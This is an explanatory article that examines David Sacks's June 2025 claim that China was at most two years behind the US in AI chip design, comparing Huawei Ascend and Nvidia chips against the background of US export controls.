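# David Sacks's claim that China is at most two years behind the US in AI chip design

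## The June 2025 interview and its background

In an interview with Bloomberg Television on 18 June 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency, estimated that China was at most two years behind the United States in the design of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. He warned that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company whose Ascend processors compete with those of the American firm Nvidia, might soon sell its chips abroad. He also argued that the US government should not make it hard for American firms to sell their chips to friendly countries.

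Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best American AI chips and of many of the machines that Chinese firms would need to make their own. The size of the American lead therefore bears on how much time the restrictions gain and whether that time is worth the lost sales. Supporters of the restrictions can argue that a two-year lead is worth defending, while critics can argue that such a short lead suggests the restrictions are not holding China back by much.

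### What Sacks said

Most accounts of the Bloomberg interview paraphrase the estimate. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported in its summary *Trump's AI Czar* that Sacks put China at most two years behind in semiconductor design. The technology site TechSpot gave a range of one and a half to two years. Two days after the interview, Sacks said on "Mornings with Maria" that Nvidia was "something like one-and-a-half or two years ahead" of Huawei, as Fox Business reported in *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025). "At most two years" is thus the upper end of a rough range.

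Sacks compared China with the United States on Bloomberg, but Huawei with Nvidia on Fox. The difference is small so long as Huawei is the best Chinese designer, as Sacks described it. Just before giving the Fox estimate, he said that the United States had a "more significant lead" in chips, hardware and the equipment for making semiconductors. He applied the figure of one and a half to two years only to Nvidia and Huawei, neither of which is in the business of building chipmaking equipment, and he is not quoted as saying that China is two years behind in that equipment.

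None of these accounts reports a measurement or a comparison of two chips from which Sacks derived the figure. He cited the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as evidence, but that success was in AI models and provides little direct evidence about who designs better chips.

He made four other statements in the interview, and they need separate treatment because each could be right or wrong without the estimate.

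Sacks said that China had become adept at getting round American export controls. That could mean smuggling, or it could mean engineering good chips with the tools China can still buy. Eight days earlier, he had played down the risk of smuggling. He told an audience in Washington that AI chips sit in "server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons", and that it is easy to check that they are where they should be. Alper (2025) reported the speech for Reuters in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*. The two remarks fit together best if he meant mainly engineering, as his phrase on Fox, that China was doing its best "to innovate, to work around the restrictions", also suggests. Tom's Hardware, in *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, blamed the narrow gap on overly tight export controls, but the words it quotes from Sacks do not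 go that far. In them, he complains about limits on American sales to the rest of the world.

Sacks also acknowledged, in TechSpot's account, that Huawei still had trouble producing high-end chips. The administration took the same position that month. On 12 June Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional hearing that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would deliver most of them within China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) also quotes him warning against "a false sense of security", since China was catching up quickly.

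Sacks's forecast about exports was less specific. TechSpot reported him as saying that Huawei "could soon begin exporting its hardware", with no date. In the passage that Tom's Hardware quotes, he said that if the United States is too restrictive in its sales to the world, there will come a time when "Huawei is everywhere when we used to have the market to ourselves". At the Washington event, he had said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". A conditional forecast like this is hard to refute, because a later absence of Huawei chips abroad could mean either that Sacks misjudged Huawei or that the US government took his advice.

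He was stricter about sales to China itself. "The leading American semiconductor should not go to China", he said, adding that export controls already addressed this. He opposed "a new globalized regime on every single GPU transaction" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI). He was referring to the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had drawn up and the Trump administration had rescinded in May. Both quotations come from a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which Village Voice News reprinted as *US official acknowledges China closing gap in chips and AI* (2025).

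Others in the industry made similar estimates that month. In the week of the interview, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said of Huawei that "our technology is a generation ahead of theirs". Tom's Hardware treated this as agreement with Sacks, but it is only if a generation of chips lasts about two years. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, had told the People's Daily on 10 June that the United States exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company "isn't that powerful yet". Neither man was neutral, since Huang wanted permission to sell more chips in China and Huawei, which was under American sanctions, had some reason to play down its strength.

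### Three to six months, or one to two years

People often confuse Sacks's two-year estimate for chip design with another figure he gave the same month. At an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on 10 June 2025, he said that China was "not years and years behind us in AI. Maybe they're three to six months." The first Reuters bulletin, Alper's *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (2025), quoted the remark without defining "AI", so a reader could easily have taken it to include chips.

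Alper's longer report added a White House clarification that Sacks had been referring to Chinese AI models, and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind their American counterparts. Within ten days, the administration had given the chip gap as one to two years, Sacks had given it as one and a half to two, and news summaries had shortened it to "at most two". The upper bound stayed the same, and no one explained why the lower bound rose by half a year. The most likely reason is that these were round numbers spoken aloud.

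Sacks stressed how close the race was because his immediate target was domestic regulation of AI, which he thought could slow American companies down. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, he told the same audience that a year earlier people had held a "misguided view or fallacy" about the size of the American lead, which let them believe the country could do more or less as it pleased. A small lead also supported his argument about exports.

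### Sacks's offices

Sacks is a technology investor and longtime Silicon Valley entrepreneur who co-founded the firm Craft Ventures in 2017. In December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump picked him as his "White House AI and Crypto Czar", a role formally titled Special Advisor for AI & Crypto. Sacks described the job as "a bridge between Silicon Valley and the tech industry" on one side and Washington on the other.

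Sacks held the post of AI and crypto czar as a special government employee, a category for outside experts whom US rules allow to work no more than 130 days in any twelve months. The cap counts only days worked, so a term that began in January 2025 could last until March 2026. On 26 March 2026 he said, again on Bloomberg Television, that he had reached the end of his term, as Nandita Bose reported for Reuters. An administration official confirmed the same day that he no longer held the post, according to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*.

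When Sacks left his post as AI and crypto adviser in March 2026, news reports described his next role as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a body of up to 24 members that makes recommendations to the president. He had already held that position for more than a year. Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025, which the Federal Register published as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), made the AI and crypto adviser one of the two co-chairs. Harvey (2025), in *Trump signals AI focus for science advisory council*, identified the co-chairs the next day as Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The day before Sacks left the adviser post, Trump appointed the council's first outside members, including Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su, who runs its American rival AMD. The full list is in The White House's *President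 Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

When Sacks made the estimate, he was the official closest to the president on AI policy, and he later took part in decisions on chip exports. Bose credits his time in office with loosening the Biden-era restrictions on AI chip shipments to China.

### What an AI chip does and who makes it

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that consist mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's words into numbers and multiplies them by these tables, one layer after another. A large model needs many billions of multiplications and additions for each word it writes. Most multiplications within a layer are independent, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units working at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor with a few fast ones. Nvidia originally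 developed such chips for computer graphics, which also require many independent calculations, while Huawei designed its Ascend line for AI.

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculating with tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that make up its arithmetic units. Manufacturers sort their production methods into process nodes, with names such as 7 nm or 3 nm. Newer nodes have smaller numbers and fit more transistors into the same area. The machines that print a die limit its size, so designers who want more computing power sometimes put two dies in one package. Huawei did this with the Ascend 910C, which according to TechSpot joins two of its earlier 910B processors, and Nvidia did it with its Blackwell chips.

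A large model's weights do not fit on the logic die, and the die's arithmetic units stand idle while they wait for data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic die. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can move to and from this memory each second. It matters most when a trained model is writing text, because the chip must reread the weights for every new word and does comparatively little arithmetic with them in between. A chip can be strong in calculation and weak in memory, or the other way round, and a single figure for how far one country trails another hides this difference.

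Most companies that design AI chips do not make them. Nvidia owns no chip factories and sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a contract manufacturer, or foundry. Huawei once worked the same way. Its chip unit, HiSilicon, designed the first Ascend 910 with software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and had TSMC produce it, as Fortune (2019) explained at the launch. By then the US government had put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and a Huawei executive said at the event that the two software firms could no longer work with the company, but that "there will always be alternative companies". In 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to foreign factories that use American technology, so Huawei could no longer use TSMC either. Since then it has relied mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

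This division of labour gives Sacks's word "design" a narrow meaning. A company can design a competitive chip and still be unable to have it made, or have it made only in small numbers and at great cost. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that American policy had to prevent "the team of Huawei and SMIC" from offering a workable alternative to American chips, a standard that covers both design and manufacturing.

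### The export controls

US export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad, and the government normally refuses licences for some goods and buyers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* says the effort to restrict China's access to advanced chips began in 2018. It lists the aims as keeping the American lead in chips and in the computing and AI that depend on them, slowing China's progress in defence and intelligence, and hindering its attempt to build a self-sufficient chip industry.

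The broad controls came in October 2022 and covered both finished AI chips above a certain performance and equipment for making advanced chips in China. The restricted equipment included the most sophisticated machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research (Fortune, 2024). A ban on chips reduces the computing power that Chinese companies can buy right away, while a ban on equipment affects what Chinese factories can produce several years later.

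The government's first definition of a "too powerful" chip, in the 2022 rule, covered only chips that passed a threshold of calculating power and could also exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Calculating power, which the rules now call total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold was 4,800, which is the score of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8). Nvidia got around the rule by keeping the calculating power of its best products, slowing down their connections, and selling the results in China as the A800 and the H800.

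Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, described what followed in testimony to the House science committee. Former officials told him that by December 2022 people inside the government already understood that these sales defeated the purpose of the policy. The Commerce Department took until October 2023 to change the thresholds and block the two chips, the A800 and H800. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the intervening twelve months exceeded $9 billion, a figure that includes other products. No precise figures exist for the two chips alone, but Allen is confident that Nvidia sold an enormous number of them.

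Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, a chip with much less computing power that stayed under the new limits. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added high-bandwidth memory to the list of controlled goods. In spring 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 too, and they were still halted when Sacks spoke to Bloomberg in June.

In July 2025 the administration reversed course and let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China, including the H20. Sacks defended the change by saying that these were not "the latest and greatest chips", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would also allow shipments of the H200, a much stronger chip. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations press briefing called it the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation. Trump continued to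 withhold the current generation, Blackwell. By the end of that week Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing objected, and by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies, as the think tank Brookings noted.

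The latest change, an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, tightened the controls again. Under the earlier controls, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on one in a data centre elsewhere. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported that the rule aimed to close this route. It requires licences for advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, because the government fears that chips sold there end up in China. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip from a designer without official approval falls under the controls, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. The law firm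 Morrison Foerster set out these provisions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The main chips and their dates

Nvidia names each generation of its chips after a scientist (Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell, Rubin) and sells several models in each generation. Huawei numbers its Ascend chips and adds a letter for later versions. Companies often announce a chip many months before customers receive it in quantity, so the table lists the announcement and volume delivery dates separately where they are far apart.

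| Chip | Company | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | Huawei | August 2019 | First Ascend chip for training AI models |
| A100 | Nvidia | May 2020 | Ampere generation |
| H100 | Nvidia | Announced March 2022, shipped from late 2022 | Hopper generation |
| A800 | Nvidia | Late 2022 | A100 with slower connections, for China |
| H800 | Nvidia | 2023 | H100 with slower connections, for China |
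| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 2023 | Successor to the 910 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 2024 | Reduced Hopper chip, for China |
| H200 | Nvidia | Announced November 2023, shipped from 2024 | Hopper chip with more and faster memory |
| B200 | Nvidia | Announced March 2024, in volume from early 2025 | Blackwell generation, two logic dies |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | Samples in 2024, in volume from 2025 | Two 910B processors in one package |
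| B300 | Nvidia | Second half of 2025 | Improved Blackwell chip |
| Ascend 950 series | Huawei | Planned in September 2025 for 2026 | Successor to the 910C |
| Rubin | Nvidia | Planned for the second half of 2026 | Successor to Blackwell |

On the day of the interview, then, the newest chip that Nvidia was shipping in quantity was the B200, and Huawei's was the 910C.

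## What "two years behind" can mean

The gap between Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's B200 can be measured in years or as a ratio of their speeds, and one measure can grow while the other shrinks. *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl 1987) shows this with men's and women's hourly pay in Finnish manufacturing. In 1976 men earned 37 percent more than women, and women earned what men had earned in 1969, so they were seven years behind. By 1981 men earned 31 percent more, but women were eleven years behind. Men's pay had hardly risen since 1976, and women's pay had only reached the men's level of 1970.

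### Lag, ratio and catch-up time

For chips, the calendar lag is the time since the leader first shipped a chip as good as the follower's best chip today. The performance ratio is how many times more powerful the leader's best chip is than the follower's on the same date. The catch-up time can mean how long the follower will take, from today, to match the leader's current best chip, or how long it will take to draw level with the leader, whose chips will have improved by then.

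A simple formula connects the lag with the ratio. Suppose that the leader's chips become g times as powerful every year. Over a lag of two years the leader improves by g × g, over a lag of three years by g × g × g, and this improvement is exactly the ratio between the two sides. Solving for the number of years gives

lag = ln(ratio) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an invented leader whose chips triple in power every two years, so that g is the square root of 3, or about 1.73. If this leader is nine times ahead, it has tripled its performance twice since it stood where the follower stands now, and the lag is four years (2.20 divided by 0.55). If the leader tripled its performance only every four years, the same ninefold ratio would mean a lag of eight.

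Sicherl also derives the two catch-up times. If the follower's chips improve by a factor h each year, the follower matches the leader's present chip after ln(ratio) / ln(h) years. It draws level with the leader only if h is larger than g, and this takes ln(ratio) / (ln(h) − ln(g)) years. A follower that also triples its performance every two years needs four years to match the leader's present chip, but by then the leader is nine times ahead again, so the follower can stay four years behind forever. To draw level within four years, it would have to improve 81-fold, because it would have to close the existing ninefold gap and match the leader's ninefold improvement over the same period. Even if it improved fivefold every two years, it would need between eight and nine years to draw level.

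The ratio can also grow while the lag stays the same. Suppose the invented leader's best chip scores 1 in year 0, 3 in year 2 and 9 in year 4, and the score then rises fivefold every two years. The follower still matches each of the leader's chips four years later.

| Year | Leader's best chip | Follower's best chip | Performance ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 4 years |
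| 6 | 45 | 3 | 15 | 4 years |
| 8 | 225 | 9 | 25 | 4 years |

When the leader's pace changes, the formula works only with the average pace over the whole lag. Using the new, faster pace in year 6 would give 3.4 years instead of four. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, projects a similar pattern for the real companies. It expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, while the ratio on paper rises from about 7 to 17.5 by 2027.

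These quantities are easy to confuse. The day after Trump announced the H200 sales, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations spoke at the council's press briefing, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. He said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China, and that Huawei would not really field an equal until 2028. "Available to China" may include imported chips, so the ratio may not describe a Chinese design. His forecast can be accurately described as a catch-up time of two to three years, counted from the briefing, or as a calendar lag of about four years, because Nvidia had been shipping the H200 since 2024.

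### Which chips count

All of these measures depend on which chip counts as each side's best. In August 2022 the Chinese designer Biren presented a chip called the BR100. Biren's slides listed a peak of 1,024 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, slightly more than the 989 trillion of Nvidia's H100, which was not yet shipping. By those figures China had no lag that summer, but HotHardware's *Chinese Chip Company Releases 77 Billion Transistor BR100 GPU* called the announcement "basically a paper launch", because Biren had not publicly demonstrated the chip. A specification sheet is evidence of the speed the designers were aiming for, but it doesn't show that the chip reaches that speed or that anyone can buy it.

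Counting from the first shipment avoids this problem, as long as the same rule applies to Nvidia. Nvidia took most of a year to go from announcing the B200 to delivering it in volume. Dating Nvidia's chips by announcement and Huawei's by delivery therefore adds that much to the gap, which is a lot when the whole estimate is one and a half to two years.

Chips that ship in small numbers are harder to judge. Huawei scheduled its Ascend 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects about 320,000 of them this year, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia chips of all kinds. If the question is strictly about design, a few working chips are enough to answer it. But low output can point to a design problem. If a company designs a die so large that most copies are defective, its designers have misjudged what the factory can do.

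A chip can also catch up in one respect and not in another. The 950DT's memory bandwidth is comparable to the H100's, but it performs only about half as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. So there is no single answer to whether its design is behind. A company that mainly runs finished models may care more about bandwidth, while one that trains models may care more about arithmetic speed, and designers have to choose which to prioritize.

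Comparing the ratios would not settle the matter either, because bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Suppose that every two years a leader triples its chips' arithmetic speed and raises their bandwidth by 50 percent. A follower four years behind in both would trail by a factor of 9 in arithmetic and 2.25 in bandwidth.

### Design skill and the factory

The best way to separate the designers' skill from the factory's is to look at a Chinese chip made in a factory that American firms could also use. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 on its 7 nm process, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. Huawei (2019) said at the launch that the chip had more computing power than any other AI processor in the world, at 256 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. TechInsights calculated the same peak from the chip's arithmetic units and clock speed. This suggests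 that Huawei's designers were close to the best when they could use a leading factory, although the figure is a theoretical peak and not the result of a test on real models.

The BR100 supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because Biren had only announced the chip. It had 77 billion transistors on a 7 nm process, while the H100 had 80 billion on a newer TSMC process, according to The Next Platform. Biren's engineers nearly made up for the older process by joining two dies in one package.

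Huawei then lost access to TSMC, and CSET describes its later chips as comparable to Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. That does not show that Huawei's designers got worse, because Huawei had also lost its American design software, while Nvidia kept access to both and continued to improve its designs. Comparing Huawei before and after the sanctions cannot isolate the effect of any one of these causes.

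If a leader's chip is six times as fast and its factory fits twice as many transistors into the same area, dividing six by two leaves a factor of three. That factor reflects design, but also die size, memory and power supply, some of which the factory influences too. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 square millimetres for the Ascend 950 series, which depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that large dies too often come out defective on SMIC's less mature process. The smaller die sacrifices computing power, but it may well be the right design for that factory.

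Shipped chips therefore can't be used to measure Chinese design skill on its own. Cases where Chinese designers could use a Taiwanese factory suggest that the gap in skill is smaller than the gap between the products, but there are few such cases and the best is from 2019.

### How long a generation was

The two industry leaders who gave estimates that month measured the gap in generations, which are not a fixed number of years. Ren Zhengfei told People's Daily's *The More Open a Country Is* (2025) on 10 June that "our single chips are still a generation behind the U.S." Two days later, a CNBC report reprinted as Newsio's *Huawei 'has got China covered' if the U.S. doesn't participate* (2025) included Jensen Huang's remark that Nvidia was a generation ahead. Their agreement is notable because they run competing companies.

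TweakTown's *NVIDIA will now release new GPU architecture every year* noted that Nvidia had released a new architecture, or basic chip design, about every two years from Ampere to Blackwell. In June 2024 Huang announced a "one-year rhythm", according to Caulfield's *'Accelerate Everything,' NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*, a post on Nvidia's own blog. King and Savov (2024) reported that an improved Blackwell chip would fill the year before Rubin. TechSpot expected major architecture changes to keep coming every two years, with important product upgrades every year. A year after Huang's announcement, "a generation" could therefore mean either one year or two.

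Even with two-year generations, a company that is one generation behind is usually more than two years behind. Its chips match the leader's previous generation, so the lag is two years on the day the leader's current generation comes out and grows to almost four by the day before the next one replaces it. In June 2025 Nvidia had been shipping Blackwell in volume for a few months and Hopper for about two and a half years. Huang's estimate therefore implies a lag of about two and a half years, more than Sacks's maximum of two, if he meant that Huawei had matched the first Hopper chip, the H100, but closer to one year if he meant the H200, the improved Hopper chip of 2024.

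Ren's remark was narrower than Huang's because he spoke only of single chips. He said Huawei made up for their weakness by clustering, or linking many chips together. *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (Lim, 2025) adds that Ren also saw packaging and stacking as ways to keep up. These methods blur the meaning of "single chip" for a two-die package like the 910C. SemiAnalysis, a research firm quoted by Asia Times, thought Huawei was a generation behind in chips but "arguably a generation ahead" in its systems of linked chips. A count of generations therefore depends on which product is compared as well as on the length of the cycle.

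### The readings that evidence can test

The Japan Times, which carried Bloomberg's own report of the interview, describes the estimate as being about "semiconductor design capabilities". Taken literally, that is a claim about skill, which chips on the market measure only indirectly. But two days later Sacks compared Nvidia with Huawei, which allows more definite readings of the estimate.

The most natural reading is a calendar lag, which requires that Huawei's best chip in June 2025 was at least as good as Nvidia's best in June 2023. This test is stricter than it may seem, because Nvidia's chips improve in steps. Only the H200 came between the H100 of late 2022 and the B200 of early 2025, and it improved memory but not arithmetic speed. A Huawei chip with an arithmetic speed between those of the A100 and the H100 was therefore about two and a half years behind. One slightly faster than the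 H100 was only months behind, because the B200 was the first Nvidia chip to match it. No chip could have been exactly two years behind in arithmetic speed. Since Sacks was speaking in round numbers, it is fair to treat a chip that roughly equalled the H100 as a near miss and to count one that fell far short of it against him. Memory bandwidth needs its own test, because the H200 improved it substantially.

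On Fox, however, Sacks said "ahead", which can also mean that Huawei would need one and a half to two years to reach Nvidia's current position. Read this way, the claim is a forecast that Huawei will ship a chip that matches the B200 between December 2026 and June 2027, and Huawei's current products and published plans are already evidence for or against it. The forward and backward readings give the same number only if both companies improve at the same pace.

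Sacks did not say that China would draw level with the United States within two years, though some listeners may have understood him that way. Fox Business quotes him only as warning that China was doing everything it could to catch up. For China to draw level in that time, Huawei's chips would have to improve faster than Nvidia's, and the performance ratio between them would have to have been shrinking since June 2025.

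## How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei's best chip when Sacks gave his estimate in June 2025 was the Ascend 910C. On paper, it did about four-fifths as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 and had nearly the same memory bandwidth. Nvidia had started shipping the H100 two and a half years before Sacks's estimate, so Huawei was somewhat further behind on both measures than his maximum of two years. By late 2026, Huawei's lag in arithmetic had grown to about four years, while its lag in bandwidth had hardly changed.

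### The specifications

The table gives peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. It includes the B200 because that was Nvidia's best chip at the time of the interview.

| Chip | Shipping from | Peak arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | TPP (rounded) | Memory | Bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 at 16 bits | 5,000 | 40 or 80 GB | up to 2.0 |
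| Nvidia H100 | Late 2022 | 989 at 16 bits, 1,979 at FP8 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| Ascend 910B | 2023 | about 390 at 16 bits | 6,200 | 64 GB | about 1.6 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | same as H100 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | Early 2025 | 4,500 at FP8, 9,000 at FP4 | 36,000 | up to 192 GB | 8 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 780 at 16 bits | 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | Second half of 2025 | 4,500 at FP8, 13,500 at FP4 | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8 |
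| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1,000 at FP8, 2,000 at FP4 | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 (planned) | 35,000 at FP4 | 140,000 | 288 GB | 22 |
| Ascend 950DT | Last quarter of 2026 (planned) | 1,000 at FP8, 2,000 at FP4 | 8,000 | 144 GB (96 GB in a smaller version) | 4 |

The figures for Huawei's 950 series come from Epoch AI and from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), the September 2025 speech in which Huawei published its chip roadmap. Xu also said that 384 of the 910C chips together deliver up to 300,000 trillion operations per second, or about 780 trillion each. The 910C joins two 910B processors, so the 910B's arithmetic and bandwidth figures are half of the 910C's. The figures for Nvidia's chips come from the company's specifications, and from Epoch AI for the B300 and Rubin.

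### The lag in June 2025

The 910C's arithmetic speed lies between those of the A100 and the H100, which puts Huawei about two and a half years behind Nvidia by release date. The lag in memory bandwidth is the same, since the 910C's 3.2 terabytes per second exceeds the A100's 2.0 but falls just short of the H100's 3.35. Huawei is only about a year behind in memory capacity, because no Nvidia chip before the H200 of 2024 could hold as much as the 910C.

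On paper, the 910C has 79 percent of the H100's arithmetic throughput and 96 percent of its bandwidth, close enough that Sacks's estimate is only slightly wrong. The 910C is further behind the B200, which has 2.9 times its arithmetic throughput and 2.5 times its bandwidth.

Two and a half years may be too low an estimate. Nvidia shipped no major new AI chip for data centres between the A100 and the H100, so any Huawei chip that beat the A100 even slightly is counted as level with Nvidia until the H100's release. The 910B of 2023 was only a quarter faster than the A100, a chip from 2020, yet this method puts it no more than about a year behind.

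One way to correct for this is to assume that Nvidia improved steadily between the two launches. TPP rose about 3.2-fold in two and a half years, or 59 percent a year. At that pace, Nvidia would have reached the 910C's score half a year before the H100 came out, which makes the lag in June 2025 about three years.

Huawei may have had a better chip in development. XPU.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void*, citing the Wall Street Journal, mentioned a more powerful 910D, with samples due by the middle of 2025. But samples would not mean that customers could buy the chip, and the roadmap Huawei published that September skipped the 910D, going from the 910C to the 950.

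### The 60 percent finding

Peak speeds are a poor guide to how fast a chip runs an actual model, and only one test result for the 910C is widely quoted. McGuire attributes it to researchers at DeepSeek in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, his December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, but gives three conflicting versions: the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100, the H100 is 60 percent better than the 910C, and the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H200.

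The first version matches the February 2025 press reports that publicized the figure. If the 910C runs at 60 percent of the H100's speed, the H100 is about 67 percent faster (1 divided by 0.6 is 1.67). If the H100 were only 60 percent faster, the 910C would run at 62.5 percent of its speed, which is a small difference. Replacing the H100 with the H200 matters more, because the H200 has over 40 percent more memory bandwidth and can generate text considerably faster.

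According to those press reports, the task was inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. McGuire does not name the task, and he cites the result to support the claim that the H200 is far better at training than any other chip available in China. An inference test is weak evidence for that claim, because training puts different demands on a chip and also depends on how well thousands of chips exchange data. The 910C's disadvantage in training could therefore be larger or smaller than 40 percent.

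DeepSeek plausibly had the experience to judge Huawei's chips. Xu said that from January to April 2025 Huawei's engineers worked to make the 910B and 910C keep up with customers' demand for inference, and that Huawei Cloud had worked around the clock to support DeepSeek's growing number of users. But the press reports gave few details of the test, and a result from early 2025 may no longer hold, since better software can make the same chip faster.

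If the finding is right, the 910C delivered about three-quarters of the performance its arithmetic rating implies. Slow memory is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because the chip had almost as much bandwidth as the H100. Immature software is a more likely cause. Assuming steady improvement between the A100 and the H100, 60 percent of an H100's performance corresponds to a lag of more than three and a half years in June 2025, so Sacks's estimate of at most two years no longer looks nearly right.

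### Why the 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C

Huawei's 2026 chips have a TPP of 8,000, down from about 12,500 for the 910C. McGuire took this drop in the roadmap as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful AI chips at scale.

The 950 scores lower than the 910C mainly because Huawei used less silicon. The 950's two dies have about 60 percent of the combined area of the 910C's two dies, and it scores 64 percent as high, so its score per square millimetre is slightly higher. These figures do not suggest that the 950 is a worse design.

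Huawei's designers also changed the number formats the chip supports. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Such coarse rounding would ruin most scientific calculations, but neural networks tolerate it well, especially if each small group of numbers shares a scaling factor. The 950 supports two formats with shared scaling factors, MXFP8 and MXFP4, as well as ordinary FP8 and Huawei's own HiF8. Xu said that HiF8 is nearly as precise as 16-bit numbers and about as efficient as FP8.

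The 910C has no circuits for FP8, so it must process FP8 numbers at its 16-bit speed of about 780 trillion operations per second. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion at FP8, 28 percent more, and 2,000 trillion at FP4, more than two and a half times as many. A model with 4-bit weights also takes up a quarter of the memory of one with 16-bit weights, so the chip can read the weights four times as fast over the same connection.

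The 950 is probably slower than the 910C for work that needs 16 bits. If its speed halves when the length of the numbers doubles, as it does on Nvidia's chips, the 950 performs about 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, over a third fewer than the 910C. The 950 also has a lower TPP, because TPP multiplies the number of operations per second by their length in bits. Which chip is better for a customer depends on the model they want to run.

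The two versions of the 950 have the same logic dies but different memory. When a model receives a question, it first processes the whole text at once. This stage, called prefill, needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. The model then writes the answer piece by piece, and during this stage, called decoding, the chip mostly waits for data. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, with cheap memory that has half the bandwidth of the 910C's. The 950DT is for decoding and training, and has two and a half times the bandwidth of the 950PR.

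When Huawei launched the 950PR in March 2026, DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* (2026) reported that it had nearly three times the performance of the H20, Nvidia's less powerful chip for China. According to McGuire, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, so the 950PR would have a little under half of the H200's. This fits the specifications, since the H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed and the 950 reaches about half of it at FP8.

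### The lag in late 2026

Huawei's 950DT is about four years behind Nvidia in arithmetic speed, counting from the first H100 shipments in late 2022. Epoch AI gives the same figure. Treating the older 910C as Huawei's best chip does not support Sacks's claim either, because the 910C is also slower than the H100 and another year and a half has since passed. Assuming steady improvement between Nvidia's A100 and H100, the lag would be about four and a half years for the 910C and five and a half for the 950DT.

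Huawei is about two and a half years behind Nvidia in memory bandwidth, the same lag as in June 2025. Its 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, about a fifth more than Nvidia's H100. Nvidia first exceeded 4 terabytes per second with the H200 in 2024.

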